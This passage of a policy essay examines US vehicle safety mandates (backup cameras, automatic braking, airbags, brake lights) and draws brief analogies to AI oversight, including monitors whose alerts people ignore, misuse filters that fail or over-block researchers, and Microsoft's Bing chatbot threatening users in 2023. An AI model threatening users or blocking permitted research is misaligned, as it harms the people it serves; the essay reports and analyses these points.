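| Device | Avoidable by a perfect driver | Device detects the person | Driver stops in time | Crashes prevented |
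|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 180-degree view | 90% | 100% | 37% | 33% |
| Camera, 130-degree view | 76% | 100% | 37% | 28% |
| Radar sensor | 54% | 84% | 18% | 8% |
| Extra rear mirrors | 33% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For cameras and sensors, the first column comes from 50 real accidents that investigators had reconstructed. The driver percentages come from experiments in which people backed up a minivan or a sedan and an obstacle with a picture of a child on it popped up behind them. All 48 drivers without a camera hit it. With a camera, between 30 and 67 percent hit it, depending on the screen and the study. Drivers with sensors often ignored the warning sound, or paused briefly and kept going. In 20 trials with extra mirrors, nobody used them to avoid the obstacle.

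NHTSA repeated the camera test in the parking lot of a daycare center, with older and younger drivers, and with a moving obstacle. It found no statistically significant differences, but the groups were so small that it could easily have missed a real one. Drivers under 25 and over 55 did hit the obstacle more often.

Most of the loss occurs at the last step, when a person has to notice and react. The same multiplication would be useful for monitoring AI agents. A monitor that flags 84 percent of dangerous actions achieves little if the person receiving the alerts acts on only 18 percent of them.

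The rule requires that the driver can see a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle. The test objects in the zone are 0.8 meters tall, about the height of an 18-month-old. The image must appear within two seconds of the driver shifting into reverse. The rule does not name a technology, but NHTSA expected every carmaker to use a camera.

### The cost per life

NHTSA estimated that a camera would cost $43 to $45 in a vehicle that already had a suitable screen and $132 to $142 in one that did not. It expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule. Equipping the other 27 percent of the 16 million vehicles sold each year would cost $546 million to $620 million.

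NHTSA expected every vehicle on the road to have a camera by about 2054, when cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year. The rule would account for 13 to 15 of those lives and would also prevent 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year. Dividing the cost by the deaths the rule would prevent, without counting injuries, gives about $37 million to $42 million per life saved.

That overstates the price, because the cameras also prevent injuries and dented bumpers. If injuries count as fractions of a life, as they did for stability control, the rule saved 20 to 30 "equivalent lives" a year. In the most favorable case, the rule cost $557 million and avoided about $80 million in repairs, medical bills and similar expenses. That leaves $477 million, or about $16 million for each of 30 equivalent lives. In the least favorable case, each equivalent life cost $26.3 million. The department valued preventing one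 death at about $9.1 million, so the rule cost 1.7 to 2.9 times as much as the standard calculation could justify. It cost at least 35 times as much per life as the stability control rule.

NHTSA estimated that the rule's benefits would total $265 million to $396 million a year and that its costs would exceed them by $161 million to $315 million. It had estimated a much higher cost for the proposed rule, $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year, mainly because it assumed then that only about 20 percent of vehicles would have cameras without a rule.

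### Benefits without a price

NHTSA defended the rule mainly by citing the statute. The agency read the Act as requiring it to address every type of vehicle up to 10,000 pounds. Since sensors and mirrors barely worked, it concluded that no cheaper rule would comply.

That reading ruled out requiring cameras only in light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs), which may have been the best compromise. Light trucks made up 43 percent of the vehicles on the road but caused 70 percent of the deaths. In the 2010 figures that Sunstein reproduces, this option cost $9.6 million to $12.5 million per equivalent life saved, compared with $11.8 million to $14.6 million for all vehicles. Carmakers had argued that ordinary cars did not need cameras, according to a rebuttal by Public Citizen. The death figures gave that argument some support, but cars caused about half of the injuries.

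NHTSA also described benefits it could not put a dollar value on. The driver is often the victim's parent, and the agency believed that the standard value of a life does not capture what it means to kill one's own child. It noted that some studies value a child's life more highly than an adult's, though it called this research unsettled. It also cited fairness, which presidential orders allow agencies to consider, because small children and frail old people can do little to protect themselves. Finally, it listed easier parking.

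In its 2010 proposal, NHTSA tentatively concluded that all this made the benefits exceed the costs. Rowell's *Valuing the Rear-view Camera Rule* (2012) objected that the agency's analysis could not support that conclusion. Sunstein notes that in the final rule, NHTSA called cameras the most effective and most cost-effective option but did not say that their benefits justified their costs.

### Sunstein's defense and the critics

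Sunstein thinks NHTSA could have made a much better case with a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unpriced benefits would have to be to close the gap. He puts the gap at about $200 million. If easier driving is worth $20 a year for each of eight million cars, that adds $160 million. Valuing a child's life at $18 million, as some research suggests, adds another $45 million and closes the gap.

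His numbers are rough. NHTSA's baseline implies about 4.3 million extra cameras a year, roughly half of his eight million. But he also counts only one year of convenience for a car that will last much longer. Dividing NHTSA's shortfall by 4.3 million vehicles gives $37 to $73 per vehicle, or $3 to $6 a year over twelve years of driving, which seems a modest price for being able to see behind the car. An AI regulator who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe could use the same break-even method. At $9.1 million per life, a safeguard that costs $500 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of an incident killing 1,000 people by about 5.5 percentage points. People can then argue about whether a reduction that large is believable.

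Counting convenience invites the objection that if cameras are worth more than they cost, car buyers will pay for them without a rule. Sunstein answers that a camera is an "experience good", meaning that people can't judge its value until they have used it. In 2019 he asked 403 Americans online what discount they would want to accept a new car without a camera. About 95 percent wanted at least $50, and only one of the 21 people who would have taken less owned a car with a camera. When he asked instead what people would pay for a camera, 87 percent named $50 or more.

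This evidence is suggestive but weak. Sunstein concedes that people who like cameras may have been more likely to buy them. More than a third of the respondents also demanded over $500 to give up a part that costs about $45, and almost half of those people did not own a camera, which does not fit the theory well. By 2014 more than half of new vehicles had cameras, so buyers were already learning what the cameras were worth, and the argument was weaker than it would have been in 2008.

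Critics of the rule mostly relied on NHTSA's own numbers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the cost per life saved was about 1.5 to more than 3 times the official value of a life. Cato used the 2010 value of $6.1 million, which the department had since raised by half. American Action Forum's *Final Rule on Vehicular Rearview Cameras* (2014) observed that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits under every estimate and that the market was already solving the problem. On the blog Overlawyered, *Your next car will have a rear-view camera…* (2014) argued that more expensive cars would leave some poor households unable to afford one. That concern is fair in principle, but $142 is a small part of the price of a new car, and households that can barely afford a car usually buy a used one.

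No company challenged the rule in court, although Sunstein thinks some challenges would have had a real chance of succeeding. He suspects that carmakers did not want to be seen fighting a rule meant to save small children, especially when most of their new cars already had cameras.

### The phase-in and the price of delay

Each carmaker had to put complying cameras in 10 percent of the vehicles it built from May 2016, 40 percent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018. This was the slowest schedule the Act allowed. NHTSA estimated that 57 percent of 2014 models already had cameras, so the industry as a whole had already exceeded the first two targets, though they may have affected a few companies that were behind. For stability control, by contrast, NHTSA had raised its early targets to match what companies were planning. Until May 2018, cameras had to meet only the requirement on what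 the driver can see. Most existing cameras met that requirement but not those for image size, response time and durability.

It is uncertain how much of the 73 percent was voluntary, because carmakers had known since 2008 that a rule was coming. NHTSA thought demand explained most of it. Honda had made cameras standard on 94 percent of its vehicles by 2013, navigation screens had made cameras cheap to add, and drivers were buying kits for older cars. But while the rule was pending, NHTSA also decided to add cameras to its new-car ratings program, which gave companies another reason to install them. As a low estimate, the agency assumed that 59 percent of new vehicles would have had cameras without the Act or the rule. That assumption raises the rule's cost to between $827 million and $924 million and its benefits to between $398 million and $595 million, so the cost still exceeds the benefits.

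Public Citizen says that, by the department's own estimates, the delay allowed 237 to 280 preventable deaths. That is the number of lives that cameras would save in about four years if every vehicle on the road had one, so it leaves out the cameras that carmakers were installing anyway. Counting those cameras gives a lower figure. According to *Government Wants Delay of Backup Camera Requirement* (Cars.com, 2011), the original proposal would have required a camera in every new vehicle by September 2014. The final rule moved that to May 2018. If voluntary adoption rose steadily from 57 percent of 2014 models to 73 percent of 2018 models, the vehicles built without cameras in between would cause roughly 70 to 85 deaths over their lifetimes that cameras could have prevented. Many of those deaths have not happened yet.

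### Crashes since then

In early insurance data, claims for Mercedes-Benz models with cameras were no lower than for those without, and Mazdas with cameras had more collision claims. NHTSA replied that the claims covered all crashes, most of which did not involve reversing. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* still called the camera's "tepid success" a red flag for anyone relying on technology to make roads safer.

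IIHS's *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016), published that November, made a better comparison. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, used police reports from 22 states to compare backing crashes among models with and without the optional camera. Cameras cut these crashes by 16 percent. The reduction was 40 percent for drivers 70 or older, who often find it hard to turn their heads, and 15 percent for younger drivers. Most of the crashes involved one car backing into another, so the study provides little evidence about children in driveways.

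*Real-world evaluation of the effectiveness of reversing camera and parking sensor technologies* (2016) examined 3,172 pedestrian injuries on public roads in New Zealand and four Australian states. The odds that an injury came from a reversing vehicle were 41 percent lower for vehicles with cameras, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 61 percent. NHTSA's laboratory estimate of 28 to 33 percent falls inside that range. For vehicles with only sensors, the odds were 31 percent lower, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. NHTSA's figure of 8 percent for sensors may therefore have been too low.

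The most dramatic result comes from a Houston trauma center, where surgeons counted the children under five treated after a vehicle backed over them. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) reported that the number fell from 7.2 per year before May 2018 to 2.7 per year afterwards. The drop is too large for the mandate to explain, because the rule changed only new vehicles, most of which already had cameras, and NHTSA estimates that even a camera in every vehicle would prevent only about a third of these crashes. Cameras may work better for toddlers than NHTSA thought, parents may have become more careful, or ambulances may have taken more children to other hospitals. The study had no comparison group that could separate these explanations. Deaths in local public records fell from 10 to 4, but these numbers are too small to show much.

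A mandatory camera also has to keep working. A vehicle can breach the standard if a fault anywhere between the lens and the screen leaves the driver without an image. Such faults had led to 21 million recalls by August 2026, and the camera itself was not the cause, according to Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls* (2026).

The largest reductions in backing crashes have come from a system that can brake without the driver. In IIHS's *Park assist helps drivers avoid backing crashes*, Cicchino found that vehicles with a camera, sensors and automatic braking in reverse had over 75 percent fewer backing crashes. The 2014 rule does not require automatic braking.

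## Automatic emergency braking

NHTSA has a standard for automatic braking when a car is moving forwards, but no carmaker has to meet it yet. The agency published it in May 2024 and gave companies until September 2029 to comply. The stability control and backup camera rules had mostly codified industry practice, but this standard set a test that none of the cars NHTSA tried had passed on every run. Carmakers sued over the test, and in November 2026 the agency, by then under a new administration, proposed giving them two more years.

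### How the system works

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road ahead with a camera, radar or both. Its computer tracks the distance to a vehicle or pedestrian in the car's path and how quickly the gap is closing. When a crash looks imminent, the system sounds a warning and lights a symbol in front of the driver. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it increases the braking force.

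Automatic emergency braking is much harder at higher speeds. A car that slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v, so it has to start braking when it is v/2a seconds from a stationary obstacle at its current speed. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 meters per second each second. From 25 miles an hour, the car needs about 8 meters to stop and can start braking 0.7 seconds away. From 50 miles an hour, it needs 31 meters and must start 1.4 seconds away. The system therefore has to recognize the obstacle from four times as far, when an attentive driver may still be about to steer around it. If it brakes hard by mistake, the car behind may run into it.

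### The 2016 agreement

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make automatic emergency braking standard without waiting for a rule. Ten companies signed up at first and ten more in March 2016, according to NHTSA. IIHS (2016) announced that the twenty represented more than 99 percent of the American market. They promised to put the system on 95 percent of new vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by the reporting year beginning September 1, 2022. Heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, had until 2026.

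NHTSA thought the pledge would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a regulation would, according to MotorWeek's *20 Automakers Commit to make Automatic Emergency Braking Standard on New Vehicles*. IIHS estimated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries during those three years.

The pledge required very little of the braking system. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes two tests, at 12 and 25 miles an hour, neither of which involved a pedestrian. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in either test, or by 5 in both. A car could hit the target at 20 miles an hour in the faster test and at 7 in the slower one and still qualify.

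The companies kept this promise, though some not until 2023, the final year allowed. Among 2017 vehicles, Tesla already had the system on nearly all of its cars and Toyota on 56 percent, while General Motors had it on 20 percent, Ford on 2 percent and Porsche on none. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that by August 2020 half of the companies had the system on more than 95 percent of their vehicles, but five were still below 50 percent. Stellantis, which makes Jeeps and Ram pickups, went from 43 percent to over 95 percent in a single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*. The Cars.com article *IIHS, Consumer Reports* noted that the last five, including General Motors and Kia, got there in 2023.

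The 95 percent target applied to all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds taken together, so a company that sold mostly cars could have met it while leaving many of its big pickups without the system. All five companies that build the heavier vehicles nevertheless reached 100 percent. Stellantis was the last, in the production year that ended in August 2026.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the agreement. Ford's 2 percent in 2017 suggests that the deadline mattered to the slower companies, but NHTSA also added automatic braking to its new-car ratings from the 2018 model year, and the two effects are hard to separate. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* projected that the commitment would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on research showing that these systems cut rear-end crashes by half.

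### People outside the car

The agreement left out the crashes that kill most people, as NHTSA pointed out in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The agreement's top test speed was 25 miles an hour, and most deaths and injuries happen above that speed. The agreement also dealt with rear-end crashes but not with crashes that kill pedestrians, which cause more deaths. In 2019, 1,798 people died in rear-end crashes in which a light vehicle (a car or light truck) struck the vehicle ahead, while 4,069 pedestrians died after the front of a light vehicle hit them, about three quarters of them in the dark. Between 2010 and 2019, all pedestrian deaths rose from 4,302 to 6,272, or from 13 to 17 percent of road deaths.

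One likely reason is that pedestrians don't buy the car. Belts and airbags protect the people who pay for them, and a backup camera at least makes parking easier. A system that stops for a stranger crossing the road gives the buyer much less, although no driver wants to hit anyone. Federal rules had also rarely focused on pedestrians. Of the standards described so far, only those on backup cameras and quiet cars mainly protected people outside the vehicle.

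The market produced some protection for pedestrians. IIHS began rating pedestrian braking in 2019 and later added tests at night, and it credits those ratings with part of the improvement in current systems, which can typically detect a person. But stopping for people at night is much harder than detecting them in daylight. When NHTSA tested six 2023 and 2024 models with a mannequin walking along the road ahead, a BMW and a Ford avoided it at up to 40 miles an hour in daylight, but only up to 25 in the dark with low beams. A Nissan hit it at every speed tested in the dark, with low or high beams. A Toyota Corolla avoided the mannequin in every pedestrian test, day and night, and NHTSA noted that it cost less than the average new car.

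### What the 2024 rule requires

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered a rule requiring all new passenger vehicles to warn the driver about vehicles and objects ahead and to brake automatically for them. NHTSA used its general authority under the 1966 Act to extend the requirement to pedestrians. Its June 2023 proposal drew more than 1,000 comments, about 970 of them from individuals.

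In NHTSA's track tests, the vehicle must not touch a dummy car or mannequin at any speed in these ranges.

| Test | Speed of the tested vehicle (mph) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 6 to 50, or 43 to 62 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 25 to 50, or 43 to 62 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 31 or 50 | Day |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 6 to 37 | Day and dark |
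| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars | 6 to 31 | Day |
| Pedestrian stands in the road | 6 to 34 | Day and dark |
| Pedestrian walks along the road | 6 to 40 | Day and dark |

Outside the tests, the system must brake for vehicles at up to 90 miles an hour and for pedestrians at up to 45. Two further tests check for false alarms by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. It must not brake hard in either test. Carmakers may not fit a switch solely to turn the system off, except in police vehicles, but a towing mode may disable it.

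The pedestrian tests are all run below 45 miles an hour, but close to half of the pedestrians killed by the fronts of light vehicles in 2019 died on roads with speed limits at least that high. The standard also has no test with a cyclist or a person in a wheelchair, although safety groups asked for both.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. It assumed that every vehicle would need better software but only 5 percent would need a second sensor. The rule would cost between $550,000 and $680,000 for each equivalent life saved, while the department values preventing a death at $11.6 million. Carmakers argued that NHTSA had underestimated the cost, but by the agency's figures the cost would have to be about 17 times higher to cancel the benefits. The more important question was therefore whether companies could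 pass the test at all.

### The dispute over the test

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected mainly to the no-contact requirement, not to automatic braking itself. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), it called the feature "game-changing" and said companies had spent more than a billion dollars developing it. It preferred the European approach, which requires the system to warn the driver and brake but allows it to reduce the severity of a crash instead of preventing it. It also predicted that cars designed to avoid any contact would brake unexpectedly and frustrate their drivers. Drivers can get rid of a device that annoys them even if it works, as happened with the ignition interlock of 1974.

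Two sensor suppliers, Adasky and Luminar, said that current technology could meet the standard, though they stood to gain from a demanding test. Other suppliers, including ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis, said the standard was impracticable.

After NHTSA published the final rule, the Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and Glickenhaus, a small sports car maker, petitioned it to reconsider. The agency replied in November 2024 in a notice with the same title as the rule (2024). It clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test that was too strict for very narrow cars, but denied nearly all the other requests.

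NHTSA relied heavily on the Corolla to support its claim that the test was practicable. In trials where the driver did not brake, the Corolla stopped short of a stationary vehicle in every run at up to 50 miles an hour. It had trouble only when it followed about half a second behind another vehicle at 50 miles an hour and that vehicle braked hard, touching the target in three of five runs at 2 to 3 miles an hour. The BMW passed that test every time, but in four of 15 runs toward a stopped vehicle at 31 miles an hour or less, it hit the target at close to its initial speed.

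The Alliance was therefore right that no car had met every requirement. NHTSA answered that the law allows "technology-forcing" standards, as the Sixth Circuit had held in the Chrysler case in 1972, and that it can set a standard before any existing car meets every requirement. The Alliance also argued that the tested cars did not support the rule, because carmakers had designed their braking systems only for the 2016 agreement. That seems to help NHTSA more than the carmakers, since systems built for such an undemanding test should have plenty of room to improve. In an IIHS test in which cars approach a stopped vehicle at 43 miles an hour, the share of models that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024.

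The petitioners asked for two changes that would have made the test easier to pass. The first was to allow contact at up to 6 miles an hour. On the published results, the Corolla would then have passed and the other five cars would still have failed. A collision between two cars at 3 miles an hour hurts almost nobody, so NHTSA could have allowed low-speed contact with vehicles and still banned contact with pedestrians, whom a slow car can knock down. The agency said only that the no-contact requirement was practicable and served safety.

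The second was to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. If a car avoids contact 99 times in 100 and an official tries it once in each of 30 test conditions, the chance that it touches something at least once is 26 percent. Under the five-out-of-seven rule, the same car would almost never fail. NHTSA's brake standard already allows several attempts in some tests, but the agency decided that this test was different. A law that required a misuse filter to refuse every dangerous request in a test set would have the same problem, since filters also fail some of the time. But a lenient rule on repeat runs could also pass a system that occasionally fails to brake at all, as the BMW's did, and in a real emergency a car has only one chance to brake.

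Carmakers also disputed the timing. NHTSA had proposed to apply most of the standard after three years, and the tests of pedestrian braking in the dark after four. Companies wanted up to eight years so they could redesign systems along with the rest of the car. The final rule gave them five years to meet the whole standard, with no phase-in, and gave small manufacturers until September 2030.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

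The Alliance sued in the D.C. Circuit on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The new administration froze pending rules, and within a week NHTSA said it was reconsidering this one, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). In February the court put the case on hold at the department's request. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was still on hold as of April 2026. The judges had not ruled on whether the test was practicable.

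On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency takes comments for 60 days and issues a final rule, although its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary from the set speed and add a procedure for checking that the system warns the driver when it breaks down. The no-contact requirement would remain for now, though NHTSA is asking for data on whether it is practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

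Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, but it gives no figures. The earlier jump from 10 to 56 percent doesn't contradict this, because the IIHS test used lower speeds than the federal one.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, partly because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That argument is weak, since a system can count towards the 90 percent without coming close to passing the federal test. The group's better argument was that the delay is inconsistent with the same department's effort to speed up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic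 braking to avoid crashes.

NHTSA has also delayed ratings that could have given companies a reason to improve pedestrian braking in the meantime. In September 2025 it moved its new ratings for pedestrian braking and other features from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). Carmakers had complained, apparently with reason, that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian test procedures.

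If NHTSA's 2024 estimate is right, having two years' worth of new vehicles meet the standard would prevent about 720 deaths over the vehicles' lifetimes. The delay would lead to fewer additional deaths than that, because NHTSA expected many models to comply before the deadline.

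## How much evidence a mandate needs

NHTSA had different evidence for each of the four features when it wrote its rules, and some of its forecasts were much more accurate than others.

| Feature and year of rule | Main evidence at the time | Predicted effect | Effect measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, 1984 | Laboratory tests and about 12,000 American cars from the 1970s | 20 to 40 percent fewer deaths with an airbag alone, 45 to 55 percent fewer with a lap and shoulder belt as well | 14 percent and 51 percent, for drivers |
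| Stability control, 2007 | Crash records of vehicles already sold with it | 69 percent fewer fatal rollovers for cars, 88 percent fewer for SUVs | 60 percent for cars, 74 percent for light trucks |
| Backup cameras, 2014 | Experiments with drivers, and 50 reconstructed accidents | 28 to 33 percent fewer backing crashes that hit people | 41 percent lower odds of such an injury, with a range of 12 to 61 percent |
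| Automatic emergency braking, 2024 | Track tests of six models, and crash statistics | At least 362 lives saved a year | None yet, because no car has to meet the standard |

NHTSA forecast well when it had plenty of crash records, as it did for stability control and for the seat belt, which provides most of the protection in the combined figure for belts and airbags. It had very few such records for airbags alone, and its forecast was 1.4 to 2.9 times the effect that researchers later measured. Crash records are better evidence partly because they reflect how ordinary drivers behave with a device.

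The department could have known much more about airbags by 1984. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, counts only about 12,100 American cars that had them in the early 1970s. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz agreed in January 1977 to build about 440,000 more for Secretary Coleman's demonstration project, which never went ahead. In 1984 NHTSA estimated that airbags would save between 3,780 and 8,630 people a year if nobody in cars with airbags wore a lap belt. NHTSA was candid about how little anyone knew in giving such a wide range, but the measured effect was still smaller than the lowest it had assumed.

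### Three cases in which early evidence misled

Since the 1986 model year, new cars have had a third brake light in the center, usually higher than the other two. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) describes a trial with 5,400 telephone company vehicles that together drove 55 million miles in a year. The half with the light had 53 percent fewer rear-end impacts in which the driver ahead was braking. Two trials with taxis gave similar results. Reductions of this size amount to about 35 percent of all rear-end crashes, and NHTSA predicted a 33 percent reduction in such crashes when it issued the rule in 1983.

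*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) used police reports from eight states to measure the light's effect once every new car had it. The light prevented 8.5 percent of rear-end crashes in 1987, but only 4.3 percent on average from 1989 to 1995, about an eighth of the forecast. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) found a 5 percent reduction in insurance claims from 1986 to 1991. Kahane and Hertz suspect that drivers got used to the light. During the trials only a few thousand cars in the country had it, so it stood out. No trial of that size, however many miles the cars covered, could have shown what would happen once the light became common.

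The rule was still a good one. The lights cost about $206 million a year and prevented $655 million of property damage. On those figures, preventing just 1.4 percent of rear-end crashes would have covered the cost, even without counting prevented injuries.

Antilock brakes release and reapply the brake many times a second when a wheel locks, which lets the driver keep steering. In NHTSA's track tests, cars with the system almost never spun, and they stopped sooner on most surfaces, though they took 28 percent longer to stop on gravel. In 1991 Congress told the agency to consider requiring antilock brakes, and by the mid-1990s carmakers were putting them in most new cars anyway.

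The crash records for antilock brakes were disappointing. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes an early analysis in which cars with antilock brakes had 24 percent fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads but 28 percent more fatal single-car run-off-road crashes. NHTSA shelved the requirement in 1996. When it reexamined the question in 2009, it found that the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Cars with antilock brakes had 9 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes and 13 percent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The brakes did prevent about 6 percent of all crashes involving cars, most of them minor.

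Nobody has fully explained the extra run-off-road crashes in cars with antilock brakes. Some drivers may have let go of the pedal when it vibrated, and others may have steered off the road because they could now steer while braking hard. In a national telephone survey, many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did or whether their own car had them. Stability control builds on the same hardware but can act without the driver touching the pedal, which may be one reason its laboratory results held up on the road.

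NHTSA's early evidence on automatic seat belts was accurate, but it came from a different design than the one many companies later chose. In the early 1980s, observers found the belts in use in 96 percent of Toyota Cressidas and 75 percent of Volkswagen Rabbits, when only 14 percent of people used ordinary belts. Both models had a shoulder belt that moved into place by itself. Under the 1984 rule, many companies chose a three-point belt that the owner could unbuckle once and then treat like an ordinary one. In 1987 IIHS inspected 253 parked cars with that type and found that owners had unbuckled over 99 percent of the belts. The agency had predicted this when it tried to rescind the requirement in 1981. Justice White had expected inertia to keep the belts in use, and he was right about the shoulder-only type, more than 95 percent of which were still connected.

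These cases suggest that a mandate needs more evidence when a mistake would be more harmful or expensive. A brake light costs about $14 and can hardly hurt anyone, so requiring it made sense even if NHTSA was wrong about its benefit by a factor of eight. Antilock brakes cost a few hundred dollars, and there was some sign that they caused crashes, so waiting was sensible. Airbags were a harder decision because they were expensive and could kill people, but could also save thousands a year. A misuse filter is more like the brake light because a faulty one is easy to replace, but it could do more harm if it blocked medical researchers for a year before anyone noticed.

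### Peltzman and risk compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman made a more general objection to safety mandates in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment that federal rules required. Peltzman projected the death rate from data for the years before the rules and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

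His explanation was that drivers trade safety for other things they want, an effect now known as risk compensation. A belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, so people drive faster. Those who crash are more likely to survive, but there are more crashes, and the pedestrians who are hit have no added protection. NHTSA discussed the idea in a section of its 1984 analysis.

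Antilock brakes offered a way to test whether safety features make drivers take more risks, since overconfidence seemed to explain the extra run-off-road crashes. In one experiment on a closed course, people who had heard about the benefits of antilock brakes and practiced with them drove faster and braked later than people in ordinary cars. Mazzae and colleagues then measured the speed of real traffic at four sites in Ohio, filming license plates to identify which cars had the system. The difference in speed was not statistically significant on wet or dry roads, and the researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to the system.

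That conclusion is a little too strong. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, and the researchers did not measure how closely drivers followed or how late they braked.

The usual estimates of how many lives seat belts save start from crashes that have already happened, so they miss any extra crashes that belts might encourage. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav avoided this problem in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) by studying how total traffic deaths changed as belt use rose in different states. They found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated, but found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

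Stability control is even harder to reconcile with Peltzman's claim. If drivers had completely offset its benefit by taking more risks, fatal rollovers would not have fallen by 60 percent or more. If they had offset part of it at the expense of pedestrians, collisions with pedestrians should have risen, but Kahane reports no significant change. Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, but the offset seems far from complete.

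A company that trusts its monitoring may give its AI agents access to more systems, or let them work longer without a person checking. A test that held the agents' access constant would miss that, just as track tests missed how drivers responded to antilock brakes.

### The evidence dilemma

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments commissioned a regular review of the evidence on AI risks. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, so they do not say how to resolve the dilemma.

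The United States waited too long to require airbags, delaying for fifteen years, and then acted too early with a 1991 law that required passenger airbags before companies had made them safe for children.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence often serve to delay regulation. It cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for decades answered proposals for regulation by saying that the science was unsettled. It also argues that the existing evidence about AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and the AI industry employs or funds a large share of the researchers. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Of the 17 researchers who called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy"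 in a 2024 article, five had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

An argument funded by industry can still be right, as the carmakers' warnings about airbags and children were. The paper is more useful for its distinction between two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, for example by banning a use. A process rule governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register a model, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documentation of shutdown procedures. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully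 adopted only one, a government AI institute.

They answer two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that process rules are cheaper than substantive ones and that the leading developers already do much of what they propose. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, and they reply that this would happen only if the disclosed facts persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. The second reply is convincing. The first is less convincing for smaller companies, and companies can also end up doing paperwork instead of making their systems safer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organization carries out the rituals of risk management without reducing risk.

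The opposing case is that delay also kills people, even when its purpose is safety. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue this from two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars. Both failed after 2017, partly because safety groups warned that the public would become crash test dummies. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but they argue that excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard" of people whom a better technology would have saved. They expect the same result from the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the country. They also accept that some vehicle mandates worked, such as those for seat belts and backup cameras.

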